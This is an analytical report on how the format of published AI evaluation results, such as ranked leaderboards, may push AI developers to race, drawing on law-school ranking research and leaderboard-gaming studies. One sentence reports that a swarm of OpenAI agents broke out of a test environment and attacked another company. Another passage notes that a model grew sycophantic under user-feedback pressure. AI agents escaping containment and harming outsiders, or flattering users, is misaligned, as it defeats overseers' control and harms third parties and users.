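# How the presentation of AI evaluation results affects racing between developers

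## What an evaluation report shows and how its format can vary

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, such as write working software or answer research-level physics questions, rather than how safely it behaves. The organization that runs the test, called the evaluator, also decides how to report the results. It can publish a leaderboard, a public list that ranks systems by score. It can also give the scores in no particular order, leave out the developers' names, or send the results only to a government office. Research on law schools has found that published rankings change how the schools behave. If AI developers react in the same way, an evaluator's choice of format could affect how quickly they build new systems and how much testing they do before release.

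### How an evaluation works and who relies on it

An evaluator chooses a capability to measure and collects tasks that require it. The evaluator then decides which tools the system may use, how many attempts it gets, and how much computation it may use on an answer. After running the system, the evaluator marks the output against an answer key or a judge's opinion and averages the marks into a score. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes these elements in detail. It leaves out studies of how a system affects people once it is in use.

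Test conditions can change a score more than the choice of system does. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its maximum effort setting and 35 at low effort, where each task cost about a tenth as much. The gap between Opus 5.5 and its closest rival, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 1 point.

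Developers also evaluate their own systems, and outsiders often cannot see the results (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Governments have set up their own testing bodies. The UK's has examined more than 30 models since November 2023. The areas it covers include cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, and autonomous behaviour (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025).

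Officials use evaluation results to decide whether a system may be released, and to whom. In 2026 OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time for capability assessments. The public release followed on July 9, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*. Officials with no say over a release still gain time to prepare. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes evaluations as an early warning of what AI agents might soon do at scale.

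Developers' own safety teams need results for a similar purpose. Many companies have written frameworks that tie precautions to capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, a "critical" rating requires the company to halt further development until safeguards reach a set standard. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cybersecurity.

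Customers want help choosing a product, and investors and other funders want to know who is making progress. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, list procurement, deployment spending and research investment among the decisions that leaderboard rankings influence. It is less clear how heavily people rely on the rankings. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers. All eight distrusted leaderboards, but the interviewers concluded that all eight still used them to narrow the choice roughly. This is a little hard to reconcile with their finding that five of the eight had little or no prior awareness of leaderboards. Seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues. The three who worked on language processing felt pressure from the rankings because reviewers of their papers expected comparisons with the top models.

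These people need different things from a result. A safety team or an official applying a threshold needs to know whether a system falls above or below it. A customer needs to know how well the system does the customer's own kind of task and what it costs (seven of Sadeghi and colleagues' eight interviewees asked for costs). Only some users need to know who came first. The informational value of a published result is how much it improves the decisions of the people who use it, so the same format can be very valuable to one reader and much less so to another.

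### Six developers and one test

In a fictional example, six developers' systems are tested on 500 tasks, each marked pass or fail. An official needs to know which systems scored above 60 per cent, because the official's office applies extra checks to those.

| Developer | Tasks solved | Score | Standard error | Chance that the true score is above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 355 | 71% | 2.0 points | over 99.9% |
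| B | 350 | 70% | 2.0 points | over 99.9% |
| C | 320 | 64% | 2.1 points | 97% |
| D | 315 | 63% | 2.2 points | 92% |
| E | 260 | 52% | 2.2 points | under 0.1% |
| F | 205 | 41% | 2.2 points | under 0.1% |

The standard error measures how far a score would typically move if the evaluator had drawn a different 500 tasks of the same kind. For a pass-or-fail test, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For A, it is √(0.71 × 0.29 / 500), or 2.0 percentage points. The chances in the last column assume that the official had no prior view of the systems.

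The test serves the official's purpose well. A and B score about five standard errors above the line, E and F score well below it, and only D's result is uncertain enough to mention.

On a ranked list, though, A comes first, even though the test is very weak evidence that A is better. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here about 2.9 points. A's lead of 1 point is about a third of that. For a reader with no prior opinion, the chance that A is the better system is about 64 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from a B lead of almost 5 points to an A lead of almost 7.

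The evaluator can compare the two systems more precisely because both took the same test. Miller recommends comparing models question by question. Models tend to miss the same questions, so some of the luck in which questions were chosen cancels out. If the correlation between A's and B's results is 0.5, this method reduces the standard error of the difference to about 2 points. A would have solved about 55 tasks that B missed, and B about 50 that A missed. The chance that A is better rises to 69 per cent, which is still weak grounds for ranking A first. To distinguish a 1-point gap from chance at the usual 95 per cent level, the evaluator would need about 8,000 tasks with this method and 16,000 without it.

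A's score is probably too high as well. If A and B were equally able, luck would decide which came first, and the winner's score would on average be about 1 point above its true level. Xu and colleagues measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a real 500-task test of software engineering with 173 entries. Two entries tied for first at 79.2 per cent. Correcting for the effect lowered both scores to 78.3, and Xu and colleagues placed 13 entries in a leading group that they could not rank from the data. The top score on that test rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

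### The six parts of a presentation format

The presentation format of a published result is everything about it except the measurement itself. The evaluator of the six developers makes six choices about format.

| Part | What the evaluator decides | Possible choices for the six developers |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Whether to sort by score | A at the top, or an order drawn by lot |
| Names | Whether to identify the developers | "Developer A", or "System 4" |
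| Precision | How finely to report | 71%; 71% give or take 4 points; "above 60%" |
| Audience | Who receives the result | The public, the six developers, or the official alone |
| Timing | When they receive it | On the day of a system's release, or six months later |
| Quality compared | What the numbers are about | Tasks solved, cost per task, or precautions taken before release |

The Artificial Analysis index publicly ranks named models and gives their scores to the nearest point. The top three scores in October were 58, 57 and 55. Each score depends on what the company chooses to compare, and it gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability a quarter of the weight each. Opus 5.5 led on three of the nine tests, and five other models led on the remaining six between them. Sorting by price would also have changed the order, as the cost per task among the ten highest scorers ranged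 from $0.96 to $13.04.

The UK government's AI Security Institute shared its test results mainly inside government and with AI companies for about two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. When it published results in December 2025, it aggregated them to show general trends, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

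Reports can vary in how precisely they present ranks as well as scores. Leaderboards often give each system a single rank with no margin of error, a practice that *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) criticises. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) prefers intervals on ranks to intervals on scores. Ordinary pairwise tests on the six developers would put A and B jointly in places 1 to 2, C and D in places 3 to 4, E fifth and F sixth, though the difference between B and C only just passes the test.

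### Which responses to pressure count as racing

Racing means that developers speed up, or take fewer precautions, because a rival is ahead or close behind. Part of the reason is commercial, since a company that holds back a model for more testing can lose market share to a less cautious one, as Bengio and colleagues note. A developer's position in the race may also matter in its own right. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. A simplified game differs from a company with a board and a legal department, but the result closely fits the definition of racing.

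Suppose B's managers see on the ranked list that B is a point behind A. Their easiest response is to tune the system to the benchmark. Their engineers might train it on tasks written to resemble the test, or on leaked test questions. This raises the score without a matching gain in general ability, and B needs to complete only six more tasks to overtake A.

B could instead invest in capability by buying more chips or starting a larger training run earlier, which would make its next system better and bring it out sooner. This is racing if B does it because of A's position, but not if B would have made the same investments anyway. Outsiders who can see the spending usually have to guess at the motive.

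Or B could release its next system earlier by testing it less. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups only days for safety evaluations. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, and that sources said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. If the sources were right, OpenAI was racing, but they blamed competition in general, and their account does not link the cuts to a published ranking. A developer may also slow down despite competitive pressure. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after a swarm of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company.

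Tuning misleads everyone who relies on the score, but it is not itself racing, because it does not produce a more capable system sooner and need not shorten safety tests. It can still lead to racing. If B's score jumps to 74 per cent, A may be unable to tell whether the gain is real and may respond with a larger training run.

Evidence that developers tune their models to leaderboards does not establish that leaderboards make them race. The two problems also need different remedies. Artificial Analysis now draws 60 per cent of its index from tests with private questions or held-out answers, which makes tuning harder but leaves the reward for coming first as large as before. The change might even strengthen the incentive to invest, because a developer that can no longer reach the top by tuning has to get there with real capability.

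The official asked only who is above 60 per cent, and the answer is A, B, C and D. A ranked list also shows who came first, which is the least reliable information on it and what A and B have most reason to compete over. Leaving out the ranking may remove information that other readers need, such as the 7-point gap between B and D for a customer choosing between them. The question is whether any format can serve the official and keep most of what other readers need without intensifying the competition between A and B.

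## How published rankings change the institutions they rank

U.S. law schools are the best-documented case of institutions reacting to a published ranking. The magazine U.S. News & World Report has ranked them every year since 1990, and its ranking gets far more attention than any other. Its main readers are applicants, who are about to spend several years and a large sum on an education they cannot inspect beforehand.

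*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, examines how the ranking affected the schools. Reactivity is the tendency of people and institutions to change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. Most of the evidence comes from interviews. *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006), a statistical companion to the project, reports 135 interviews with deans, admissions and careers directors, and faculty from more than 50 schools.

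### How a ranking changes a school

Espeland and Sauder identified two mechanisms. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. Suppose a law school's score slips by a meaningless amount and the school drops several places. Strong applicants go elsewhere, so the next class has lower scores on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The magazine's formula includes LSAT scores, so the school drops again, and this time its students really are weaker. One administrator whose school had fallen a tier recalled applicants asking, "Well, why should I come to you? You're in the third tier."

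Rankings can also become self-fulfilling through people other than applicants. The magazine surveys professors, lawyers and judges about the reputation of schools that many of them barely know, and these respondents may rely on the previous year's list. University presidents may use ranks to decide which departments should get money. Schools also change to fit the ranking formula, which then describes them better than it did at first.

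The other mechanism is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of one thing. In the years Sauder and Lancaster studied, the magazine's formula weighted reputation at 40 per cent, selectivity at 25, graduates' employment at 20 and faculty resources at 15. The magazine added up each school's points and rescaled the totals so that the top school had 100. If Yale came top with 22 points and the University of Alabama earned 10.4, Alabama's published score was 100 × 10.4 / 22, or 47.3.

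A ranking lets readers compare any two law schools in a few seconds, which was impossible before, but the comparison omits anything outside the formula, such as the quality of teaching. The stated weights can also mislead. Sauder and Lancaster cite a 1998 analysis in which Stephen Klein and Laura Hamilton explained 90 per cent of the differences in rank by the median LSAT score of the entering class alone. Ranking also makes each school's position depend on all the others, so a school can improve and still fall in the ranking.

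Espeland and Sauder found that law schools responded to rankings by reallocating money, redefining staff's work and gaming the figures. Deans told them that spending on marketing had risen sharply, and schools mailed glossy brochures to the people who filled in the reputation survey. Schools shifted scholarships from poorer students to applicants with high LSAT scores. Careers offices turned their focus from advising students to maximizing the employment figure.

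In 2002, Dale Whitman, then acting president of the Association of American Law Schools, listed some blunt ways that schools gamed the rankings. Schools encouraged applications from people they would never admit, because rejecting them made the school look selective. They kept the first-year class small and filled the empty seats with transfer students, whose scores did not count. They gave unemployed graduates temporary jobs.

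A few deans welcomed the ranking. One told the researchers that before it existed a dean could "pontificate about how great his program was" and that this had become harder. Most disliked it, so the interviews call for some caution, because a dean who has made an unpopular decision may blame the ranking for it. The magazine also ranked every accredited school, which left no unranked schools for comparison. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how schools responded to the ranking than of how much it changed them.

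### Why the schools could not shield themselves

Organizations often respond to outside demands by complying only on paper, which sociologists call decoupling. A university, for example, can write a policy and appoint someone to oversee it while the teaching goes on as before. In *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009), Sauder and Espeland asked why law schools had not managed to do this with rankings.

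Their answer draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that people under constant observation begin to supervise themselves. The ranking keeps schools under observation from a distance all year and measures them all against a single standard. A school that exists to train lawyers for a poor rural region, for example, appears only as a low-ranked school. Administrators internalized the pressure. They were anxious about falling, and some were tempted by the idea that they could manipulate the numbers. Even resisting the ranking drew them in, because a dean has to master the formula before attacking it.

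In 2003, 178 of the 186 deans of accredited schools signed a letter warning applicants about the ranking, but their schools still had to compete in it. One dean told the researchers that faculty and administrators dismiss the ranking until their school drops, and then trustees and alumni ask why they should give money. Because a magazine publishes each school's position as a number, a school cannot easily hide it from its funders.

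### What one place was worth

Sauder and Lancaster estimated how much the rankings affected admissions, using data for 1996 to 2003. They compared each school with itself over time, so lasting differences between schools, such as being public or having a famous tax programme, could not explain the result. In those years the magazine gave individual ranks to only the top 50 schools. It divided the other 130 or so into three tiers and listed each tier alphabetically.

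| Outcome | One place higher within the top 50 | Top 50 compared with the bottom tier |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 19 more | 177 more |
| Share of applicants with LSAT scores of 160 or above | up 0.13 points | up 2.6 points |
| Share of admitted students who enrol | up 0.18 points | no significant difference |
| Share of applicants admitted | down 0.2 points | no significant difference |

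Moving up ten places within the top 50 was associated with about the same increase in applications as moving from the bottom tier to the top one. Readers who saw exact ranks evidently used them. The format may not explain all of this, though, because the numbered schools were also the most sought-after and drew applicants from across the country.

Much of what readers responded to was noise. About 68 per cent of the numbered schools changed rank each year, mostly because their scores were so close that a trivial change moved them past several others. A's one-point lead over B in the fictional test of six developers has the same problem, but here there is evidence that people acted on the difference.

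Sauder and Lancaster illustrate the effect with the University of Wisconsin, which fell from 23rd to 43rd in 1997. Applications dropped the following year from 1,915 to 1,536, a loss of 379. The regression estimate of 19 applications per place predicts almost exactly that loss for a fall of 20 places. But applications to top-tier schools fell by 9 per cent on average, so Wisconsin would probably have lost about 170 applications anyway. The remaining 207 come to roughly 10 per place, about half the regression estimate, though a single school cannot settle the size of the effect.

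The spiral that administrators feared is also weak, at least through applicants, the channel that Sauder and Lancaster measured. They found that each extra percentage point of applicants with high LSAT scores raised a school's later rank by about half a place. A school that falls ten places loses 1.3 points of such applicants, which lowers it by another two-thirds of a place. Each round of the loop therefore adds a fall about a fifteenth the size of the one that started it. The losses could build up over many years, and donors and new faculty might respond more strongly than applicants. Henderson and Morriss, in *Student Quality as Measured by LSAT Scores*, found that a school's starting position strongly predicted how its LSAT scores changed between 1993 and 2004. A spiral could produce that pattern, but so could the advantages that wealthy schools had before rankings began.

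### Who responded, and who did not

Stake and Alexeev (2015), in *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?*, questioned how much of this the ranking had caused. Many schools published tables showing an applicant's chances of admission at each combination of grades and test scores. Applicants who seemed to be matching themselves to schools by tier might have been using those tables instead. Admission rates at rising schools could also have fallen without any strategy by the schools, because a school has fewer places left to offer when more admitted students accept.

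Stake and Alexeev bought up to 20 years of data from the magazine and used a statistical method designed for quantities that depend heavily on their own past values. They still found that applicants, law professors and the lawyers who filled in the reputation surveys responded to the rankings, with the clearest effects for lower-ranked schools. They also found signs of an effect on tuition at schools outside the top 40.

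The survey result means that the magazine was partly measuring its own earlier rankings, which Stake and Alexeev call an echo effect. The arithmetic is simple. Let *w* be the weight on factors that merely repeat last year's overall score *S*, and let *I* be the value of everything else. Then this year's score is

S(t) = w × S(t − 1) + (1 − w) × I

and the gap between *S* and *I* shrinks by a factor of *w* each year. In the long run the score settles at *I*, and the echoing factors contribute no information of their own, whatever weight the formula gives them.

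Echoes also increase the benefit of cheating. If the reputation surveys, with their 40 per cent weight, were pure echoes, a school that gained 10 points by misreporting its figures once would still be 4 points up the next year and 1.6 the year after. The gains would eventually add up to almost 17 point-years. The same applies to legal manipulation. A school could admit a smaller class for one year to raise its median LSAT score, then return to its normal size and keep part of the gain. Stake and Alexeev found only partial echoes, so the real advantage would fade faster.

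Employers were the exception, as Stake and Alexeev found no evidence that a change in a school's rank affected its graduates' starting salaries or the percentage who found work. This counts against one of the main defences of the ranking. The law professor Russell Korobkin had argued that its accuracy hardly matters, because its real use is to bring the best students and the best employers together at the same schools. The ranking can do this only if employers follow it as well as students.

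The schools supplied the salary and employment figures and had reasons to inflate them, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, lawyers surveyed about a school changed their opinion of it when its rank changed, but employers did not pay its graduates any differently. A survey respondent faces no consequences for misjudging a school, whereas an employer who overpays for a weak graduate finds out within months. Employers can also interview candidates and look at their grades. The people who relied on the ranking were mostly those who could not check quality for themselves or had little to lose by being wrong.

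Even applicants may have stopped paying much attention to the U.S. News ranking. *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings* (Frye and Ryan, 2025) compares changes in schools' ranks with changes in their entering students' credentials a year later. For rank changes from 2014–15 to 2020–21, the seven yearly correlations were all close to zero, between −0.12 and 0.09. Frye and Ryan suggest that applicants now have many other sources of information, and conclude that schools can safely ignore the ranking.

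The data don't fully support that conclusion. Both quantities are year-to-year changes in rank, which are noisy, and an effect as small as the one Sauder and Lancaster estimated would be hard to see in a simple correlation between them. Frye and Ryan's earlier work had found that students ranked schools in broadly the same order as the magazine did. Applicants may well care whether a school is 5th or 40th without caring that it has moved from 23rd to 26th. Credit Slips' *Law School Rankings* (2022), a blog post about a study of all law school applications from 1989 to 2017, reports that rank matters to students at the very top of the list and much less below it. This is hard to reconcile with the stronger effects Stake and Alexeev found among lower-ranked schools.

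### Rank without reward

A law school that rises in the ranking gets better students and happier donors, so its behaviour cannot show whether it values rank itself or only these benefits. Researchers can separate the two motives in experiments by telling people their rank when nothing depends on it.

*Rank Incentives* (2012), by the economist Iwan Barankay, reports a three-year randomized workplace trial with 1,754 furniture salespeople. Their commission depended only on their own sales, and a high rank brought no extra money. All of them had been receiving their rank before the trial, and Barankay stopped telling some of them. Separately, he told some of the salespeople how much they would have to sell to reach the top 10, 25 or 50 per cent.

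The salespeople who no longer learned their rank sold 11 per cent more, an increase of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Only the men's sales changed. Salespeople who were given sales targets along with their rank sold more than those given only their rank, but not significantly more than those given no feedback. The effect of withholding rank was larger for people who had more scope to sell other brands instead. Barankay attributes this to people turning to something else when they rank lower than they expected.

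*The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (2014), by Gary Charness, David Masclet and Marie Claire Villeval, reports the opposite effect on effort in a laboratory experiment. Participants earned a flat wage for a task, regardless of their effort or rank. Those who learned how they compared with others worked harder on average. When the experimenters gave them the chance, some also paid from their own earnings to sabotage another participant's work or inflate their own result. The possibility of sabotage badly damaged performance. Giving participants a shared group identity reduced sabotage among peers.

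The results on effort may differ partly because Barankay's salespeople had other brands to sell, while the laboratory participants had fewer ways to turn their attention elsewhere. The salespeople also lived with their ranks for years, so they had more time to become discouraged than participants who spent an afternoon in a laboratory.

In both experiments people reacted to a rank that carried no reward, so removing the money attached to a leaderboard would not necessarily make it harmless. Paying to inflate one's own result is fairly similar to tuning a system to a benchmark. Neither experiment supports the idea that publishing ranks makes everyone try harder. Some people who do badly may give up on the ranked task, and an AI developer that cannot lead on general capability might likewise compete on price or concentrate on coding.

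Organizations, like individuals, can worry about their status. Sauder and Lancaster cite research by Kimberly Elsbach and Roderick Kramer, who found that even small changes in business school rankings set off identity crises inside the schools.

### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

As with law schools, a small number of AI developers compete at the top, and many of the people who choose between them cannot judge quality unaided. Sadeghi and colleagues' interviewees reportedly used leaderboards they distrusted, much as law school deans denounced a ranking they could not safely ignore.

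Close scores could be an even bigger problem for AI than for law schools. Law schools' scores bunch together in the middle of the ranking, while the very best schools are well separated. Yale had the highest score in every year that Sauder and Lancaster studied. In the Artificial Analysis index, the top three systems were within 3 points of each other. Small changes there can alter which system comes first, the position that gets the most attention.

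The market for AI rankings is more divided than the one for law schools, which U.S. News dominated with a single list. AI developers face many tests with different leaders. Sauder and Espeland have argued, by comparing law schools with business schools, that having several rankings weakens the influence of each. A developer that comes third on one list can advertise its first place on another, but it then has several lists to tune its models for.

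A bigger difference is that developers can test each other's products. On the day developer A releases a system, developer B can buy access and run whatever tests it likes, including ones that no evaluator publishes. B could therefore find out that it is behind even without a ranked list, unless the system ahead of it is unreleased. If racing comes mainly from what developers know about each other, the way evaluators present results has little influence on it.

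The law school evidence suggests that rankings can also change institutions through the people who read them. Deans already knew which schools were good, and many thought the ranking was inaccurate, but they responded to it because applicants, trustees and alumni read it. For AI developers, the corresponding audiences would be investors, potential recruits, journalists and customers who do no testing of their own. A large company that tries several systems on its own work is more like the employers, who showed no sign of following the law school ranking. The effect of how results are presented therefore probably depends on how much of a developer's money and talent comes from people who cannot check the results themselves.

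AI capability is also worth money whether or not anyone ranks it. When a law school gives an unemployed graduate a temporary job to improve its figures, the ranking is almost the only reason, and the practice would presumably stop if the ranking disappeared. A larger training run produces a system that customers will pay for, so most of the incentive would remain even if there were no leaderboards. To measure what a ranking adds, an evaluator has to separate its effect from a commercial motive that may be much larger. This was less of a problem in the law school studies.

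The studies of rankings recorded changes in spending, admissions and reported figures, but did not measure haste or skipped precautions. The closest AI equivalents of the changes they recorded are tuning and shifts in investment. Unlike a law school, which admits one class a year and cannot bring the next one forward, a developer can release its next system a month early by testing it less.

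## Whether AI developers react to rankings

When a law school fell in the rankings, its dean came under pressure from applicants, trustees and alumni. An AI developer might face similar pressure from customers, investors, recruits or governments, and its managers might also adopt a rank as a target of their own. Researchers have documented how developers tune their models to leaderboards, and journalists have reported how companies respond to rivals, but very little of this work isolates the effect of a published rank.

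### From a published rank to a developer's decision

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps these channels and uses the map to build a simulation with six developers, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In the simulation, customers see scores on leaderboards and in the news, and funders give more money to high scorers, which gives developers another reason to raise their scores. The map is a useful guide to where to look for evidence, but the researchers wrote these links into the simulation, so its results cannot show that the links exist. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses.

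The best data on customers come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models through one connection. Switching models there takes little effort, so if customers follow rankings closely, the traffic should reflect it. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) matched OpenRouter's traffic to ratings from LM Arena, a leaderboard on which members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Models within 150 points of the leader handled 70 per cent of the tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A model 150 points behind the leader would win about 30 per cent of their comparisons.

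Usage also spread across more developers. Raman and colleagues calculated an "effective number" of developers, meaning how many equally popular developers would produce the same concentration of traffic. It rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. A developer apparently needs to be near the top to get much business on OpenRouter, but it does not need to be first. Even the need to be near the top may have little to do with the leaderboard, because OpenRouter's users can try the models themselves and would drop a bad one anyway. An earlier study of the service, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet processed the most input text per day and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the most output, so customers had no single favourite.

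Developers clearly expect people to notice their scores. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2 per cent were used by only one developer, and 38.5 per cent appeared in only one announcement. A few were widely used, including GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and the coding test LiveCodeBench. They concluded that developers use benchmarks in announcements more to tell a story of progress than to allow comparison.

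Developers can choose among many tests, which should weaken the pressure from any single one. LM Arena is harder to avoid because it ranks most well-known models whether or not their developers mention it.

There is little evidence on whether investors react to rankings. PPC Land reported that Google's share price soared after a new Gemini model beat OpenAI's on industry benchmarks in November 2025. But investors were also reacting to the product itself, and one price movement is not enough to isolate the effect of the benchmark results. Prediction market payouts are tied more closely to rank. On Polymarket, traders have bet on which company would have the best AI model at the end of a month, as determined by the LM Arena ranking. But the winnings go to traders, and such bets probably don't influence developers much.

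The case that rankings affect developers through recruitment is even weaker. Researchers may well prefer to work for the top-ranked company, but there is no good evidence on how much rank matters to them, and recruits are not among the six kinds of actor that Dave and colleagues model.

Governments react to capability results, but mainly to how capable a system is rather than where it ranks. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because US officials wanted time to assess it, and they would presumably have wanted the same for an equally capable model in second place. Dave and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols. If anything, these government responses slow releases.

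### OpenAI's "code red"

The best evidence that a developer has adopted a rank as an internal target comes from OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" in early December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents.

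In the memo, which The Wall Street Journal obtained, Altman wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM [A]rena". Tangermann quotes this line in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* and adds that OpenAI's staff followed the leaderboard closely. Altman, the head of a leading developer, was telling the company to aim for first place on a named public ranking during a campaign to speed up work because a rival was gaining, which fits the definition of racing fairly well.

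It is much less clear that the ranking caused the campaign. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) describes several other reasons for alarm. Gemini's app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. Preliminary figures suggested that visits to ChatGPT fell in November. The investment firm Menlo Ventures put OpenAI's share of the business market at 27 per cent, against 40 for Anthropic and 21 for Google, though OpenAI disputes the figures and points out that Menlo invests in Anthropic. Even without LM Arena's ranking, OpenAI could have learned that Google was catching up by watching its own traffic fall and testing Gemini 3.

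In mid-December, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which regained the lead on many closely watched benchmarks. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the company had been working on the model for months and that the code red did not directly determine the release timing, although the extra resources had helped. OpenAI had an obvious interest in not appearing rushed. But a model like GPT-5.2 takes longer than two weeks to build, so the code red can only have affected the last stages of development.

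Earlier emergencies also suggest that developers respond to rivals with or without a leaderboard. In 2022, the year before LM Arena launched, Google declared its own code red when its chief executive warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of Search (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI had previously called code reds over the Chinese developer DeepSeek and over Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 Altman admitted that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in products and in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) reported this admission alongside revenue figures of over $65 billion a year for Anthropic and about $40 billion for OpenAI.

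The 2025 code red also led OpenAI to postpone some work on agents, and Tangermann cites the Journal's suggestion that the company might have to pause its pursuit of artificial general intelligence to concentrate on ChatGPT. Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals", meaning feedback from users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that an earlier update had made the model sycophantic because the company focused too much on short-term feedback. A leaderboard based on users' votes rewards similar qualities. A developer chasing first place on LM Arena might therefore put less work into dangerous capabilities and more into making its model agreeable, a different problem from the one that usually worries people about racing.

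### Private testing on LM Arena

The evidence of tuning is much stronger, because it comes from records of what developers submitted. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million comparisons on LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and make only the best one public. Meta tested as many as 27 in one month before releasing Llama 4.

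Luck inflates a winner's score, as it did for A in the fictional test, and the effect grows with the number of attempts. If a developer submits 27 equally good versions, and each rating has a random error of about 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. With two versions, it would be about 6 points too high. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so comparing them was partly ordinary product testing, but readers cannot correct for the luck if they never see the other scores.

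Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of all the data on the leaderboard and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7 per cent between them. They also trained a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts. The experiment shows how much a developer could gain by training on such data, but not how much any developer has gained.

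Singh and several co-authors disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after noticing that one of its models appeared in fewer comparisons than its rivals. Their recommendations included banning developers from withdrawing scores and limiting each one to a fixed number of private versions, perhaps three at a time. LM Arena's operators disputed some of the paper's figures. They also said that every developer was welcome to submit models, and that it was not unfair to one developer if another chose to submit more. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of favouritism, but it doesn't address the statistical objection that all the published scores would be too high if every developer could submit 27 versions and hide 26.

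A developer may even be able to move up without improving its score. Ratings on this kind of leaderboard depend on which opponents a model faces. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested the effect of adding ten copies of another, carefully chosen model. One model rose from 19th place to 4th, though most moved much less. On existing leaderboards, including or excluding one family of models shifted others by up to four places.

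Developers also spend money directly on scores. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get top results on the reasoning test ARC-AGI. Although this is a lot for one benchmark, it is very little for a company like OpenAI, which was worth $500 billion at the time of its code red.

### Why tuning may never settle down

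Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, offer a mathematical explanation for why developers keep tuning. In their game, an evaluator announces how it will run a test, and developers then decide simultaneously how much effort to put into tuning for it. Each has a model whose true capability tuning cannot change. Developer *i* receives

Uᵢ = R(rank of i) − c(eᵢ)

where eᵢ is its tuning effort, c is the cost of that effort and R is the reward for its place on the list, such as extra users or publicity. The developers reach a Nash equilibrium if none of them could do better by changing only its own effort.

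Chen and colleagues prove that if an equilibrium exists, it ranks the models correctly. They assume that a weaker model needs more tuning to reach any given score, and that this disadvantage does not shrink as the target score rises. Under these assumptions, whenever a developer would benefit from tuning a weaker model into the lead, the stronger model's developer would benefit from overtaking it.

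In the game-theoretic model, no developer tunes in equilibrium. The last developer on the list gains nothing from effort that leaves it last, so it makes none. The developer above it is then not at risk of being overtaken from below, so it can save its effort too, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up to the top.

But if nobody is tuning, a little effort may be enough to gain a place. Let *r* be a developer's place on the list and e*ᵣ the effort it needs to pass the one directly above. The peace holds only if, for every place,

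c(e*ᵣ) ≥ R(r − 1) − R(r)

so that overtaking costs at least as much as the extra place is worth. If this fails anywhere on the list, there is no equilibrium at all.

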